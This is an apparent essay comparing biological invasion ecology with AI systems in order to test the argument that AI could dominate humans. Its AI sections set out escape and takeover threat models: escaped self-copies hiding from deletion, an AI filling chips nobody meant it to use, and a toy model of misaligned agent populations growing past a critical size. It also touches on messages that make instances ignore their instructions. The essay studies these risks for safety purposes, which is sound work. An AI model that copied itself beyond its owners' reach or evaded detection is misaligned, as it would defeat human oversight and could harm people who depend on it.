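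In *Decoupling the dimensions of plant invasion success reveals divergent trait syndromes*, Nunez-Mir, Bradley and Guo measured the success of 622 invasive plants in the United States in three ways: how abundant a plant is where it grows, how many kinds of region it lives in, and how large its range is. Plants that tolerate a wide range of difficult conditions, such as dry soil or high ground, tended to have larger ranges and live in more kinds of region. Local abundance depended more on traits that help a plant compete, such as height and large seeds, but this was clear only for non-woody plants. Genome size, the study's one indicator of a fast life cycle, mattered only for the range of vines. A plant can therefore be widespread without being abundant anywhere.

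Other studies have found few useful traits. In *Differences in evolutionary history translate into differences in invasion success* (2014), Yessoufou, Gere and colleagues tested 38 traits in 77 mammals introduced to South Africa. Only four had a marginal link with being a strong invader, and chance alone would produce about two. One of the four was a shorter pregnancy, which fits the fast theory. The best predictor was how long a species had evolved separately from its relatives. However, the study took its strong invaders from a government list of prohibited species, so its results may partly reflect which species officials worry about. *Quantifying and Predicting the Spread of Established Non-Native Fishes in Peninsular Florida* (2025) concludes from earlier research that no trait has consistently predicted success at every stage, in every group and in every region.

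### How many arrive, and how often

The number of individuals that people release predicts success more reliably than any trait does. Ecologists call this introduction effort, or propagule pressure, and it includes how many individuals arrive at once and how often more arrive. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of plants and animals and found that introduction effort had a positive effect on establishment in every subset analysed, from small experiments to worldwide surveys.

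Experiments are the best evidence because the researchers decide how many individuals to release. In 11 experiments, releasing ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishing a population by 11.1. If a group of 10 had a 25% chance, a group of 100 would have about a 79% chance. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 individuals. Populations with fewer than 10 founders usually failed, and adding founders beyond 100 helped little.

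Small founding populations die out partly through bad luck, for example when all five founders are the same sex. Another reason is the Allee effect, in which a population's growth per head rises with its size, for example because animals in a larger group find mates more easily. In the strong form of the effect, a population below a critical size shrinks even without bad luck.

Some researchers argued that the link in birds came from flaws in the historical records. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (2020) reanalysed the data behind one such argument and found a highly significant relationship. The experiments also weaken the objection, since they don't depend on historical records.

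The comparisons between species need more caution. Capellini and colleagues measured introduction effort by the number of places where people had released a species, and counted the species as established if it succeeded in at least one of them. By that definition, a species released in more places is more likely to count as established, even if all species are equally good at establishing. If every release had a 30% chance of success, a species released in one place would have a 30% chance of being counted as established, and a species released in five places would have an 83% chance. That advantage is real, but it comes from the number of tries rather than from the species' traits.

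Introduction effort also predicted which established mammals went on to spread, when their populations were already too large to die out by chance. Capellini and colleagues suggest that repeated releases add genetic variety, which helps the population adapt when conditions change.

Fast reproduction also looks more important than it is in some comparisons because people tend to trade and introduce species that already breed fast. Street, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2023), in *Human activities favour prolific life histories in both traded and introduced vertebrates*, found that traded mammals, reptiles and amphibians breed faster and for more years than untraded ones, and that the traded species people introduce are even more prolific. Such animals are easier to farm and sell. A list of successful invaders will therefore contain many prolific species partly because those species had more chances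 to invade.

### How fast AI systems multiply

AI instances multiply far faster than any animal because a company can load the same weights onto thousands of chips at once. In September 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents concurrently. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A bird population growing by 30% a year would need 35 years to increase 10,000-fold. Agents can also start other agents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes systems that run for days and coordinate "subagents", which take on parts of a task.

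Faster copying fills the available chips sooner but doesn't raise the carrying capacity, K, which people set by building data centres and deciding what to run there. Engineers can also raise K without new chips by reducing the compute each copy of a model needs, and if the model earns money, its owner has a reason to buy more chips. In both cases K rises because the model is useful, largely regardless of how quickly it copies itself.

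The bird simulations also support this. Extra growth stopped helping at about 30% a year, and AI instances can be copied so much faster than that that their copying speed is a poor predictor of whether they would last. Copying speed would matter more if an AI system gained access to chips that nobody meant it to use, because it could fill them with copies before anyone noticed. The number of copies it could then sustain would still depend on how many chips it could reach and keep.

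AI systems also avoid the trade-off between the fast and slow strategies. An animal that puts more into its young has less left for its own survival, but copying a model takes nothing from the original. Stored weights can sit unused for years and then run again, much as some plants survive droughts as seeds in the soil. An AI instance doesn't need a mate, so a population can start from a single copy, and the critical range of 10 to 100 founders shouldn't apply except where a task needs many instances working together.

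### Release by choice

The closest parallel between AI and introduced species is introduction effort. People release AI systems on purpose, in huge numbers and into almost every kind of business. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent products passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026, less than two weeks after the company launched one of them. No animal has been introduced like that. People choose which models to release more widely, as they do with species, and they favour those that are useful and cheap to run.

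This makes AI systems abundant, but it doesn't show that they could sustain themselves. Allen and colleagues did not count an animal as introduced if people were keeping it alive, as in a zoo. They also left out species that people kept releasing, such as popular pets, because nobody could tell whether those populations would last without further releases. By these standards, today's AI systems are neither introduced nor established, because companies keep them running.

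Even so, the number of deployments matters for risk. Suppose that in one deployment in a million, an AI system had both the opportunity and the tendency to copy itself somewhere its owner couldn't reach. This would probably never happen in a thousand deployments, but we would expect it about ten times in ten million. The true rate is unknown and may be far lower. But ecologists advise limiting releases of potentially invasive species because nobody can reliably predict which ones will succeed, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

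### Copies that fail together

A large population is safer mainly because its members don't all die of the same thing at the same time. Suppose people are trying to find and delete ten stray copies of a model, and each copy has a 50% chance of surviving the month. If the copies' fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If the copies are identical and hidden in the same way, one detection method might find all of them or none, in which case the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 2, the same as for a single copy.

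Genetically similar plants are vulnerable to the same diseases. In the 1840s, many poor families in Ireland lived on a single variety of potato, the Lumper. Farmers grew it from pieces of tuber, so the plants were nearly identical genetically, and when a disease arrived that could kill one of them, it could kill nearly all of them. In 1970, most maize in the United States shared a trait that seed companies had bred into it to make hybrid seed cheaper to produce. That trait also made the plants vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed about 15% of the national crop.

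However, cloning doesn't stop a species from spreading. Nunez-Mir and colleagues found that invasive plants that can regrow from fragments or make clones tended to have larger ranges, particularly among non-woody plants. All 622 species in the study were already successful, so it can't show how many clonal plants failed. The result is consistent with cloning being an advantage until a disease arrives that the clones can't resist.

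AI instances that share weights also share flaws. If a message makes one instance ignore its instructions, it will often work on the others, and anyone with a copy of the model can search for such messages for as long as they like. Unlike potatoes in a field, instances of one model work with different instructions, tools and data, so a flaw that matters in one setting may have no effect in another. A developer can also correct a flaw in every instance it controls by replacing the weights, while a farmer can't change the genes of potatoes already planted.

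Escaped copies would lose that protection. People could study a captured copy, find a weakness, and use it against all the others. The copies could retrain themselves to become less alike, but their goals might then diverge, which would make it harder for them to act together.

Shared flaws are also a danger to people. If training gives a model a harmful goal, every instance has it, and thousands of them could start to misbehave under the same conditions. A shared flaw may do more harm to the people who rely on a model than to the model itself. The potato survived the Irish famine as a species, but about a million people died. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on one AI lineage, they would all stop working at once when it failed, even if its developer could restore the model from a backup the next day.

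## Does intelligence or adaptability predict success?

The second species argument is that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, rather than their numbers or fast breeding. Ecologists have tested the more modest claim that intelligent animals survive better in unfamiliar places. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain protects an animal from changing conditions by letting it change its behaviour within its lifetime. For example, a bird that might otherwise starve during its first winter in a new country may survive by working out how to open an unfamiliar seed. Species can also adapt by natural selection, but that takes generations, and a small founding population may die out first.

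### Brain size and survival in new places

Nobody has given the same intelligence tests to hundreds of species, so researchers use brain size as a stand-in. Because big animals have big brains whatever their abilities, researchers usually measure relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size.

In 2005, the ecologist Daniel Sol and his team examined more than 600 bird introductions and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish a population. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, found the same in 443 introductions of 66 mammal species. The link remained after they accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses.

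Their estimate implies that doubling a species' brain size without changing its body size would multiply its odds of establishing by 1.8 or 3.8, depending on whether they used common or natural logarithms for brain size. About 77% of the introductions succeeded, and for a species with that chance, the doubling would raise it to 86% or 93%. These figures are quite uncertain, because the standard error is a third of the estimate. The number of animals released was a stronger predictor than brain size. Yearly fecundity made no clear difference in this sample, although Capellini and colleagues found in a larger one that bigger litters helped.

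Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, extended the test to 561 introductions of 72 species of amphibians and reptiles. Species with larger brains for their body size did better in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions, but the evidence was clear in only three of the six. In two of the others, tropical Africa and tropical Asia, only three introductions failed in total, too few to show what separates success from failure. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy.

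These studies may not be measuring intelligence. Amphibians and reptiles don't have a forebrain like that of birds and mammals, and Amiel and colleagues point out that larger brains might have helped through better senses or coordination. Relative brain size is also a doubtful measure of cognition in mammals and birds. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a comparison in which absolute brain size predicted animals' performance on self-control tests, but relative brain size had no strong link with performance. In Sol and colleagues' mammals, relative brain size predicted success but absolute brain size did not, so what helped them may differ from the ability that the self-control tests measured.

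A large brain doesn't seem to help birds reach and settle new places unaided. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared 121 bird families and found that large-brained families were no more likely to have species on oceanic islands. Common colonisers include small-brained pigeons and rails as well as large-brained crows and parrots. Island birds do have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but mainly because larger brains evolved after they arrived. *How to behave when marooned* lists a study of 40 species of crow and raven in which brain size also did not predict which ones colonised islands.

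*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* also found no sign that, among parrots people brought to the United States, larger-brained species were more likely to start breeding there. The only significant predictor was how long ago a species first arrived. But parrots all have fairly large brains, which makes any effect of brain size harder to detect.

### What a large brain costs

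A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to grow. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) cites a comparison of primates that used standard deviations, a unit for how much species typically differ. Species with a relative brain size one standard deviation larger started breeding 0.6 standard deviations later and had a birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower, but their maximum lifespan was only 0.2 standard deviations longer. The largest-brained primates have a maximum population growth rate close to zero, so even a small rise in deaths could put them into decline.

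Song and van Schaik found a benefit that may make up for this. Across 18 wild primate species, an increase of one standard deviation in relative brain size was associated with a 0.8 standard deviation improvement in the survival of young females to breeding age, probably because large-brained parents are better at protecting and feeding their young. Another possibility is that slow-breeding mothers live longer, which keeps their young alive, and that brain size has little effect.

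*Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that marsupials with larger brains for their body size tend to have smaller litters, and it found no other clear correlate. Larger litters help mammals establish themselves and spread, so smaller litters may offset some of the advantage of a larger brain.

Studies disagree about whether large brains make mammals more or less likely to go extinct. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione et al., 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when humans were spreading and the climate was changing. The survivors' brains were on average 53% larger than those of extinct species of the same body size, or 14% larger after a fuller correction for how closely the species are related. Body size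 still mattered most. But Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) found that among 474 living mammal species, large brains indirectly raised the risk of extinction by slowing reproduction, with no direct benefit to offset this.

AI has a version of the same trade-off, because more capable models often need more computation. If one model needs four times as many chips per copy as another, the same data centre can run only a quarter as many copies, so greater ability lowers the carrying capacity, K. Animals can't get around their trade-off quickly, but engineers can often train a small model to reproduce much of what a large one does.

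### Tolerance without a brain

An animal can also cope with harsh conditions by tolerating them. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives the example of grouse, which live all year in cold, changeable places without large brains. Many grouse can live on conifer needles and buds, so they don't need to work out where to find better food.

Plants have no brain, and those that grow in the widest range of climates tend to be the most widespread and abundant. *General laws of biodiversity* (Moulatlet, Merow and Maitner, 2025) mapped about 250,000 species of land plant and measured the range of climates in which each one grows. In every major group, species with a broader range of climates occupied larger areas. In tropical forests, the few tree species that make up most of the trees had broader climatic ranges than the rest. *Ecological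 winners* (Chadwick, 2025) reports that about 1% of tree species account for 60–70% of the world's trees.

Part of this link comes from the way the study measured tolerance. A plant that grows across half a continent will encounter more climates than one confined to a valley, even if both could survive the same conditions. To test this, Moulatlet and colleagues kept every species where it was and randomised the climate maps 50 times. In most of the world, the link was stronger with the real maps than with the randomised ones, but not in Asia and Oceania. Nearly half of the species had three or fewer usable records, and a plant that botanists have rarely recorded will look intolerant even if it isn't. The link is probably real, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from tolerance.

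Traits other than tolerance can also help a species dominate, and which ones help depends on the place. *Species functional traits affect regional and local dominance across western Amazonian forests* (Matas-Granados, Fortunel and colleagues, 2025) combined counts of 93,719 trees in 503 plots with data on the traits of 2,609 species. The dominant species, which together make up half the trees in a habitat, were mostly either abundant in a few places or thinly spread over many. The table shows the traits associated with each pattern, with trunk thickness as a stand-in for height.

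| Habitat | Most abundant species overall | Dominant species that grow densely | Dominant species found in many plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flooded | Large leaves, thick trunks, heavy seeds | Thin trunks | Thick trunks, heavy seeds |
| Floodplain | Thick trunks | Small leaves, thin trunks, dense wood | Large leaves, light wood, heavy seeds |
| Swamp | Low-nitrogen leaves, heavy seeds | Low-nitrogen leaves, thin trunks | High-nitrogen leaves, thick trunks, heavy seeds |
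| White sand | Thick, low-nitrogen leaves | Thick, low-nitrogen leaves, dense wood | No clear link |

In floodplains, tree species with dense wood tend to be locally abundant, while those with light wood tend to be widespread, so a species can't easily be both. Matas-Granados suggests in her summary, *Understanding how functional traits define tree species dominance in Amazonian forests*, that tough leaves and dense wood protect a tree from plant-eaters and save water, while leaves and wood that take fewer resources to build let it grow fast and colonise new sites. The seed-weight results are less certain because weights were available for only 29% of the species, mostly the common ones.

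### Objections to the intelligence premise

AI Impacts points out that elephants don't dominate moths, but this is a poor test of whether intelligence brings control, because the two animals need few of the same things and rarely get in each other's way. A better example, from the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, is that leopards sometimes kill the chimpanzees they share forests with, even though chimpanzees are probably more intelligent. The post's author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others.

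Chimpanzees can kill mice but have never controlled them. Humans have controlled mice only on a few islands, despite thousands of years of using cats, traps and poison. Even human intelligence gives only limited control over an animal that breeds quickly and hides well.

Thousands of pairs of species that differ in intelligence live side by side, so if greater intelligence usually brought control, we would expect many examples, but there is roughly one, the human case. Step 1 of the second species argument is only that intelligence explains that case. Step 2 depends on intelligence having the same effect in a new "species", and the other animals give little reason to expect that.

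The more intelligent side doesn't always win a conflict. People who expect it to are often thinking of games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A reply to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best option is then to swerve. This tactic takes very little intelligence, but a smarter driver might anticipate it or use it first, so the example shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee a win.

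Another objection is that "cognitive ability" is too broad. *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, a study of two lizard species, counts an animal as intelligent if it can solve new problems quickly, solve one problem in several ways, and solve several kinds of problem. A definition like this makes the premise testable, and the evidence from introduced animals suggests that intelligence gives a modest benefit. Some people would also include planning, persuasion, coordination and anything else that helps a species get its way. The premise is then true almost by definition, but applying it to AI systems would require showing that they have those particular abilities rather than intelligence in some other respect.

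### Could control begin only above a threshold?

Those who think intelligence explains human dominance can accept most of these objections but reply that intelligence lets a species dominate others only above some threshold. A species above it can make weapons, plan years ahead and build on what earlier generations learned, while being cleverer below it only helps an animal find a little more food or escape a few more predators. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* favours this view, holding that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind and that smaller differences in intelligence have little effect on which species dominates.

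One fossil study seems to count against the idea that intelligence matters only above a threshold. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) examined fossils of 88 carnivore species from the past four million years. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) Large carnivores died out faster as hominin brains grew from under 500 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's, to about 1,500, while the extinction rate of small carnivores didn't change. A model in which brain growth started to matter only after a certain date fitted the data moderately worse.

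Forest cover shrank over the same period and fits the extinctions about as well as hominin brain size does. Faurby and colleagues still favour hominins as the cause, partly because large carnivores didn't decline in North America, where forests were also shrinking. They suggest that early hominins drove predators away from their kills and ate the meat. That would be impact rather than control, because the hominins weren't deciding how many predators there should be. Their impact could have grown gradually over millions of years even if control began only at a threshold.

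Only one species is above the supposed threshold, so we can't tell what the threshold consists of. Suppose one theory is that control requires only enough intelligence, and another is that it also requires hands and a long period of shared learning. Both predict that humans control other species and that chimpanzees, leopards and elephants don't, so observing this gives us no reason to prefer either theory. They differ on whether a machine that reasons better than any human but has no hands could gain control.

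Human history is some evidence against the theory that intelligence alone lets a species dominate others. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence were enough, it is hard to see why humans took so long to gain that much control over other species. A large part of the reason is probably that they first had to accumulate knowledge.

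The human case also can't show whether there is another threshold above human intelligence. According to one reply to the forum post, a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and since humans already do, AI could only do it faster. Even if that is right, a large enough difference in speed could leave people unable to follow or respond to what AI systems were doing.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

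AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are highly intelligent by the lizard study's definition, because they solve new problems quickly, in more than one way and in many fields.

An AI system may be better at mathematics than nearly every mathematician and still have less independent control over land and water than a beaver. AI systems have very little control of their own over physical resources, since companies own the chips and pay for the electricity. An agent can spend money or send messages through accounts that a user connects, but the user can usually disconnect them.

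The gap between what AI systems can work out and what they control is evidence against the simplest version of the intelligence premise, that ability automatically brings control. It is much weaker evidence about the future, since a similar gap existed for humans 100,000 years ago. AI systems have had these abilities for a very short time, and people decide what most of them can access and which tasks they work on. Whether greater intelligence brings any wish to dominate is a separate question.

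The gap may also reflect which abilities have advanced fastest. A computer can check a proof or test a program within minutes, so a model can practise on millions of them. Running a mine or winning an election takes years, and people often can't tell afterwards which decisions helped. Success in mathematics is therefore only a rough guide to how well an AI system would gain and keep resources.

We would learn more from cases where people give AI systems real resources to manage. If agents with their own budgets and factories consistently did better than human managers, without people correcting them, that would suggest limited access had been holding them back. If they kept failing at ordinary problems such as late deliveries and broken machines, a lack of ability would be the better explanation.

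### Broad skills and narrow physical needs

AI systems and widespread plants are adaptable in different ways. One model can draft a contract, correct a program and explain a blood test, but it needs working chips and steady electricity to run, and large models also need cooling and spare parts from a few factories. A common grass can do far fewer things, but it can survive drought, frost and grazing.

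Data centres can operate in deserts and near the Arctic because people supply the power and cooling, so their locations aren't evidence that AI systems tolerate a broad range of environments. People also grow tomatoes in Iceland by heating greenhouses, which doesn't make the plant any better at surviving an Icelandic winter.

Smaller models can run on a laptop or a phone, though they are usually less capable. The most capable models run in large numbers at a few sites, while weaker ones can be spread thinly over millions of devices, a pattern loosely similar to the two kinds of dominant tree in the Amazon. A model on a laptop would be harder for people to find and remove, but it would have less computing power.

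Broad skills could help AI systems tolerate a wider range of physical conditions if they learned to run power plants, make chips and repair their own hardware. For now, even a model that can prove famous theorems depends on a power supply that grass doesn't need, and it would stop running if a power cut outlasted the data centre's batteries and generators.

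## What does cooperation add?

AI Impacts' second version of the argument attributes human dominance to coordination as well as cognition. Humans are unusual in both, so we can't tell from humans alone how much each contributed. Ants make it easier to separate the two, because a single ant has a tiny brain but many species live in colonies of thousands or even millions that find food, raise young and fight together.

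Social insects make up most of the insect mass in the world's soil and leaf litter. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined about 7,000 measurements to estimate the dry weight of arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives) there. Insects account for about two-thirds of that weight, including about 40% from termites and 10% from ants. Together, termites and ants make up roughly three-quarters of the insect mass, although ants are only about one in 200 of the individual arthropods. Cooperation is one possible reason, but termites can also digest wood, which few other animals can do. Measurements above ground are too sparse for a similar breakdown.

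### Why ants help each other

Most worker ants don't reproduce, which looks like a trait that natural selection should remove. Biologists explain it by kin selection: a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when this happens:

relatedness × benefit > cost

The benefit is the number of extra offspring the relative raises, and the cost is the number the helper gives up. Relatedness is 1/2 for full sisters in most animals and 0 for strangers. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, the gene for helping becomes more common, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. The gene becomes rarer if the animal does the same for a stranger. In an ant colony with a single queen, workers usually help close relatives.

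The ants that have spread furthest around the world form supercolonies, in which workers, queens and young move freely between many nests. *Evolution of supercolonies* (Giraud, Pedersen and Keller, 2002) describes a supercolony of Argentine ants that stretches 6,000 kilometres from Italy to Spain's Atlantic coast. Its workers never attacked each other, even when they came from distant and genetically different nests, but they were always extremely aggressive towards workers from a second supercolony.

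The science journalist John Whitfield writes in *Ant geopolitics* that ants recognise nestmates by a blend of waxy chemicals on their bodies. A worker can accept an ant it has never met, so memory doesn't limit the size of the group. According to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, the dominant Argentine ant supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California probably descend from the same introduction, and their members don't fight each other. Different supercolonies do fight where they meet. Whitfield reports that about 15 million ants died in six months along one border near San Diego, and the border mostly stayed in place.

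Ants in a supercolony can live more densely because they don't use workers to fight their neighbours. Buczkowski, Wang and Craig (2023), in *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants*, call supercolonies "perhaps the most important factor" in the success of invasive ants. Whitfield notes that all five ant species on a well-known list of the world's 100 worst invaders form supercolonies. *The underdog invader* describes a big-headed ant supercolony in Australia that covers up to 3,000 kilometres.

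Argentine ants also form supercolonies in their native South America, but they don't take over there. A supercolony may grow to a few hundred metres across before it reaches a barrier or another colony. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel and Pedersen, 2009) found that about a third of these supercolonies were replaced by others each year. Much the same cooperation led to dominance only after people carried the ants to places without their usual rivals. Surroundings can also change how a species cooperates. The odorous house ant, native to North America, typically lives in small, single-queen colonies in natural areas but forms supercolonies in cities.

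Supercolonies are hard to explain by kin selection because they have so many queens that nestmates can be almost unrelated. *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* explains that if workers help unrelated ants, selection should favour selfish females that become queens instead of working. According to Whitfield, nobody has found a supercolony that collapsed for this reason. Vogel and Pedersen suggest that competition between supercolonies preserves cooperation, presumably because a supercolony with too many females that don't work would be outcompeted by its neighbours. Competition would not preserve cooperation in a supercolony that has no neighbours.

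Supercolonies aren't always completely peaceful either. *Limited dispersal and an unexpected aggression pattern in a native supercolonial ant* reports that ants of a native European species were more aggressive towards ants from other nests than towards nestmates, though less so than towards another species. Invasive ants also suffer unexplained population crashes. A survey of Madeira between 2014 and 2021 found no Argentine ants, although the island had probably been a source of earlier invasions.

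Supercolonies can have a large impact while they last. In California, Argentine ants have replaced the larger native ants that horned lizards ate, and the lizards go hungry because they don't seem to recognise the smaller ants as food. The ants harmed the lizards without deciding how many there should be. Cooperation has made animals with tiny brains abundant and influential along whole coastlines, but has given them very little control over other species.

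### Many cheap workers or a few strong ones?

An ant colony with a limited food supply can raise a few sturdy workers or many flimsy ones. *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025) examined this choice by measuring cuticle, the hard outer layer that protects an ant but uses scarce nutrients such as nitrogen. In three-dimensional X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species, cuticle made up between 6.6% and 35% of a worker's volume, depending on the species.

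Ant species with larger colonies had less cuticle for their body size. Their workers tended to be larger, though earlier researchers had expected them to be smaller. Thin cuticle could free nutrients for more workers, but a large colony also protects its members, so they need less armour. Models in which cuticle drives colony size fitted slightly better than the reverse, but the difference was too small to establish which drives the other. Some leafcutter and army ants have colonies of millions and still have reasonably armoured workers, perhaps because their diets supply more nitrogen.

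Lineages with thin cuticles also split into new species faster. The study found no such link for colony size, so it gives no direct evidence that large colonies help a lineage diversify.

Whether numbers beat strength in a fight depends on how many fighters can attack at once. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled this during the First World War. If everyone on both sides can attack, each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies:

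dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the sizes of the two armies, and a and b are the rates at which one soldier on each side kills enemies. The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so army A wins if aA² is larger than bB². This is called the square law because the size of each army is squared. If ten soldiers fight five who kill at the same rate, the ten win with about nine left (√(100 − 25) ≈ 8.7). Each of the five would have to kill four times as fast to make the fight even. In a passage so narrow that soldiers can only fight one against one, killing twice as fast would be enough.

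*Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes the same two extremes in animal fights: several members of a large group may attack one opponent together, or they may have to wait their turn. Lymbery, Webber and Didham tested the effect of terrain in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023). They put 20 Australian meat ants, which always beat Argentine ants one on one, against up to 200 Argentine ants in plastic containers that were either empty or had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips.

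*Ant warfare*, by the same researchers, describes similar battles in a video game. A small force of knights could defeat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, but nine knights could defeat up to 70 where water channelled the attackers. The ant experiment measured deaths among the meat ants, so it shows that obstacles help the stronger fighters, but not that they would win. This effect may partly explain why invasive ants do well on disturbed land, which often has less undergrowth and debris.

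AI developers face a similar choice between many copies of a small model and fewer copies of a large one. More agents should help most when a task splits into parts they can do separately. If each step depends on the last, extra agents may only hinder the work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a study of 260 configurations in which coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. Even on suitable tasks, the gains may be far smaller than the square law suggests. *Ecology of AI Agents* cites tests of up to 1,024 agents on software tasks in which the success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, so doubling from 500 agents to 1,000 helped about as much as doubling from 5 to 10.

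### Populations that grow only when they are large

Cooperation can also determine whether a population survives. In 1932, the ecologists Warder Clyde Allee and E. S. Bowen showed that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver lived longer in a group than alone. The Allee effect, named after Allee, also makes small groups of founders more likely to die out. In its weak form, a small population still grows, but more slowly per head than a larger one. Only the strong form has a critical size below which the population shrinks.

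Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka apply the strong form to AI in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Their model describes a population of misaligned agents that tries to add members while losing others. With time measured in intervals as long as one attempt, the population changes at this rate:

dN/dt = N(κ p(N) − μ)

N is the number of active agents, and p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by all of them to add members succeeds. After a success, the population gains an average of κ new agents for each existing one. In every interval it also loses a fraction μ of its agents, for example because people shut them down or they use up their computing budget.

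The population grows if p(N), each agent's chance of success in a population of size N, exceeds μ/κ. If the agents worked independently, this chance would not depend on N, so there would be no critical size. If larger groups succeed more often, a population can shrink when it is small and grow when it is large, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

For example, if κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, p(N) must exceed 0.2. Suppose a single agent succeeds 5% of the time, and the chance of success rises with the number of agents as p(N) = 1 − 0.95 N^(−β), where β measures how much collaboration helps. The critical size is then (0.95/0.8)^(1/β), which is about 31 agents if β is 0.05 and about 970 if β is 0.025.

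| Number of agents | Growth per interval if β = 0.05 | Growth per interval if β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.3% | −4.8% |
| 100 | +2.3% | −2.3% |
| 1,000 | +6.4% | Just above zero |
| 10,000 | +10.0% | +2.3% |

All of these inputs are invented, and the critical size is very sensitive to them. Doubling the population lowers the chance of failure by 3.4% with the higher β and by 1.7% with the lower one. That difference would be hard to measure, but it changes the critical size by a factor of about 30. If the population lost 15% of its agents per interval instead of 10%, the critical size for β = 0.05 would rise from 31 to about 450. If it lost 50% or more, it couldn't grow at any size.

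In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a developer tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that they would all shrink, but a group of more than about 463 would grow. They note that OpenAI's published results for teams on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled settings, measuring how success changes, and re-estimating the critical size for each new generation of models.

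They call their model a "toy theory" and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. It relies on several assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- The agents' useful work increases in proportion to their number, or at least as a power of it, without communication becoming a bottleneck.
- Each further step of searching for a solution solves the same fraction of the remaining cases, but the work required multiplies with every step. This gives p(N) its form.
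- A success adds agents in proportion to the number already there.
- Computing power and other resources never run short, so there is no carrying capacity.
- The fraction lost stays constant, even though a larger population might be easier to detect.

The last two assumptions may make large populations look more dangerous than they are. A carrying capacity would eventually stop growth, and if it were below the critical size, the population would never take off. The assumption about useful work is easier to examine now that researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents work together.

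### Do copies of a model cooperate like nestmates?

Copies of a model have the same weights but don't necessarily have the same goals. Two instances can represent a buyer and a seller, and each may then try to get a better deal at the other's expense. Relatedness alone would suggest that copies should cooperate better than any ants. If we treat identical weights like identical genes, their relatedness is 1, and under Hamilton's rule, natural selection would favour helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. But the rule describes what selection favours over generations, and AI companies mostly train models to do what users ask, not to help other copies.

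Being identical can make it harder for agents to divide up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. With one model, Sol, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, the average fell to 5.1, but when each saw a different number, it rose to 7.25. The different numbers probably helped by giving otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently. They didn't help Haiku agents, which made the same choice in all conditions.

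Paliskara and colleagues studied what happens when agents work for different people who need the same resource. They ran five models in 77 scenarios, comparing teams in which each person had their own agent with a single agent that coordinated everyone's requests. The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message each other.

| Setting | Measure of success | Teams (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
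|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for software changes | Share of the best achievable value | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% |

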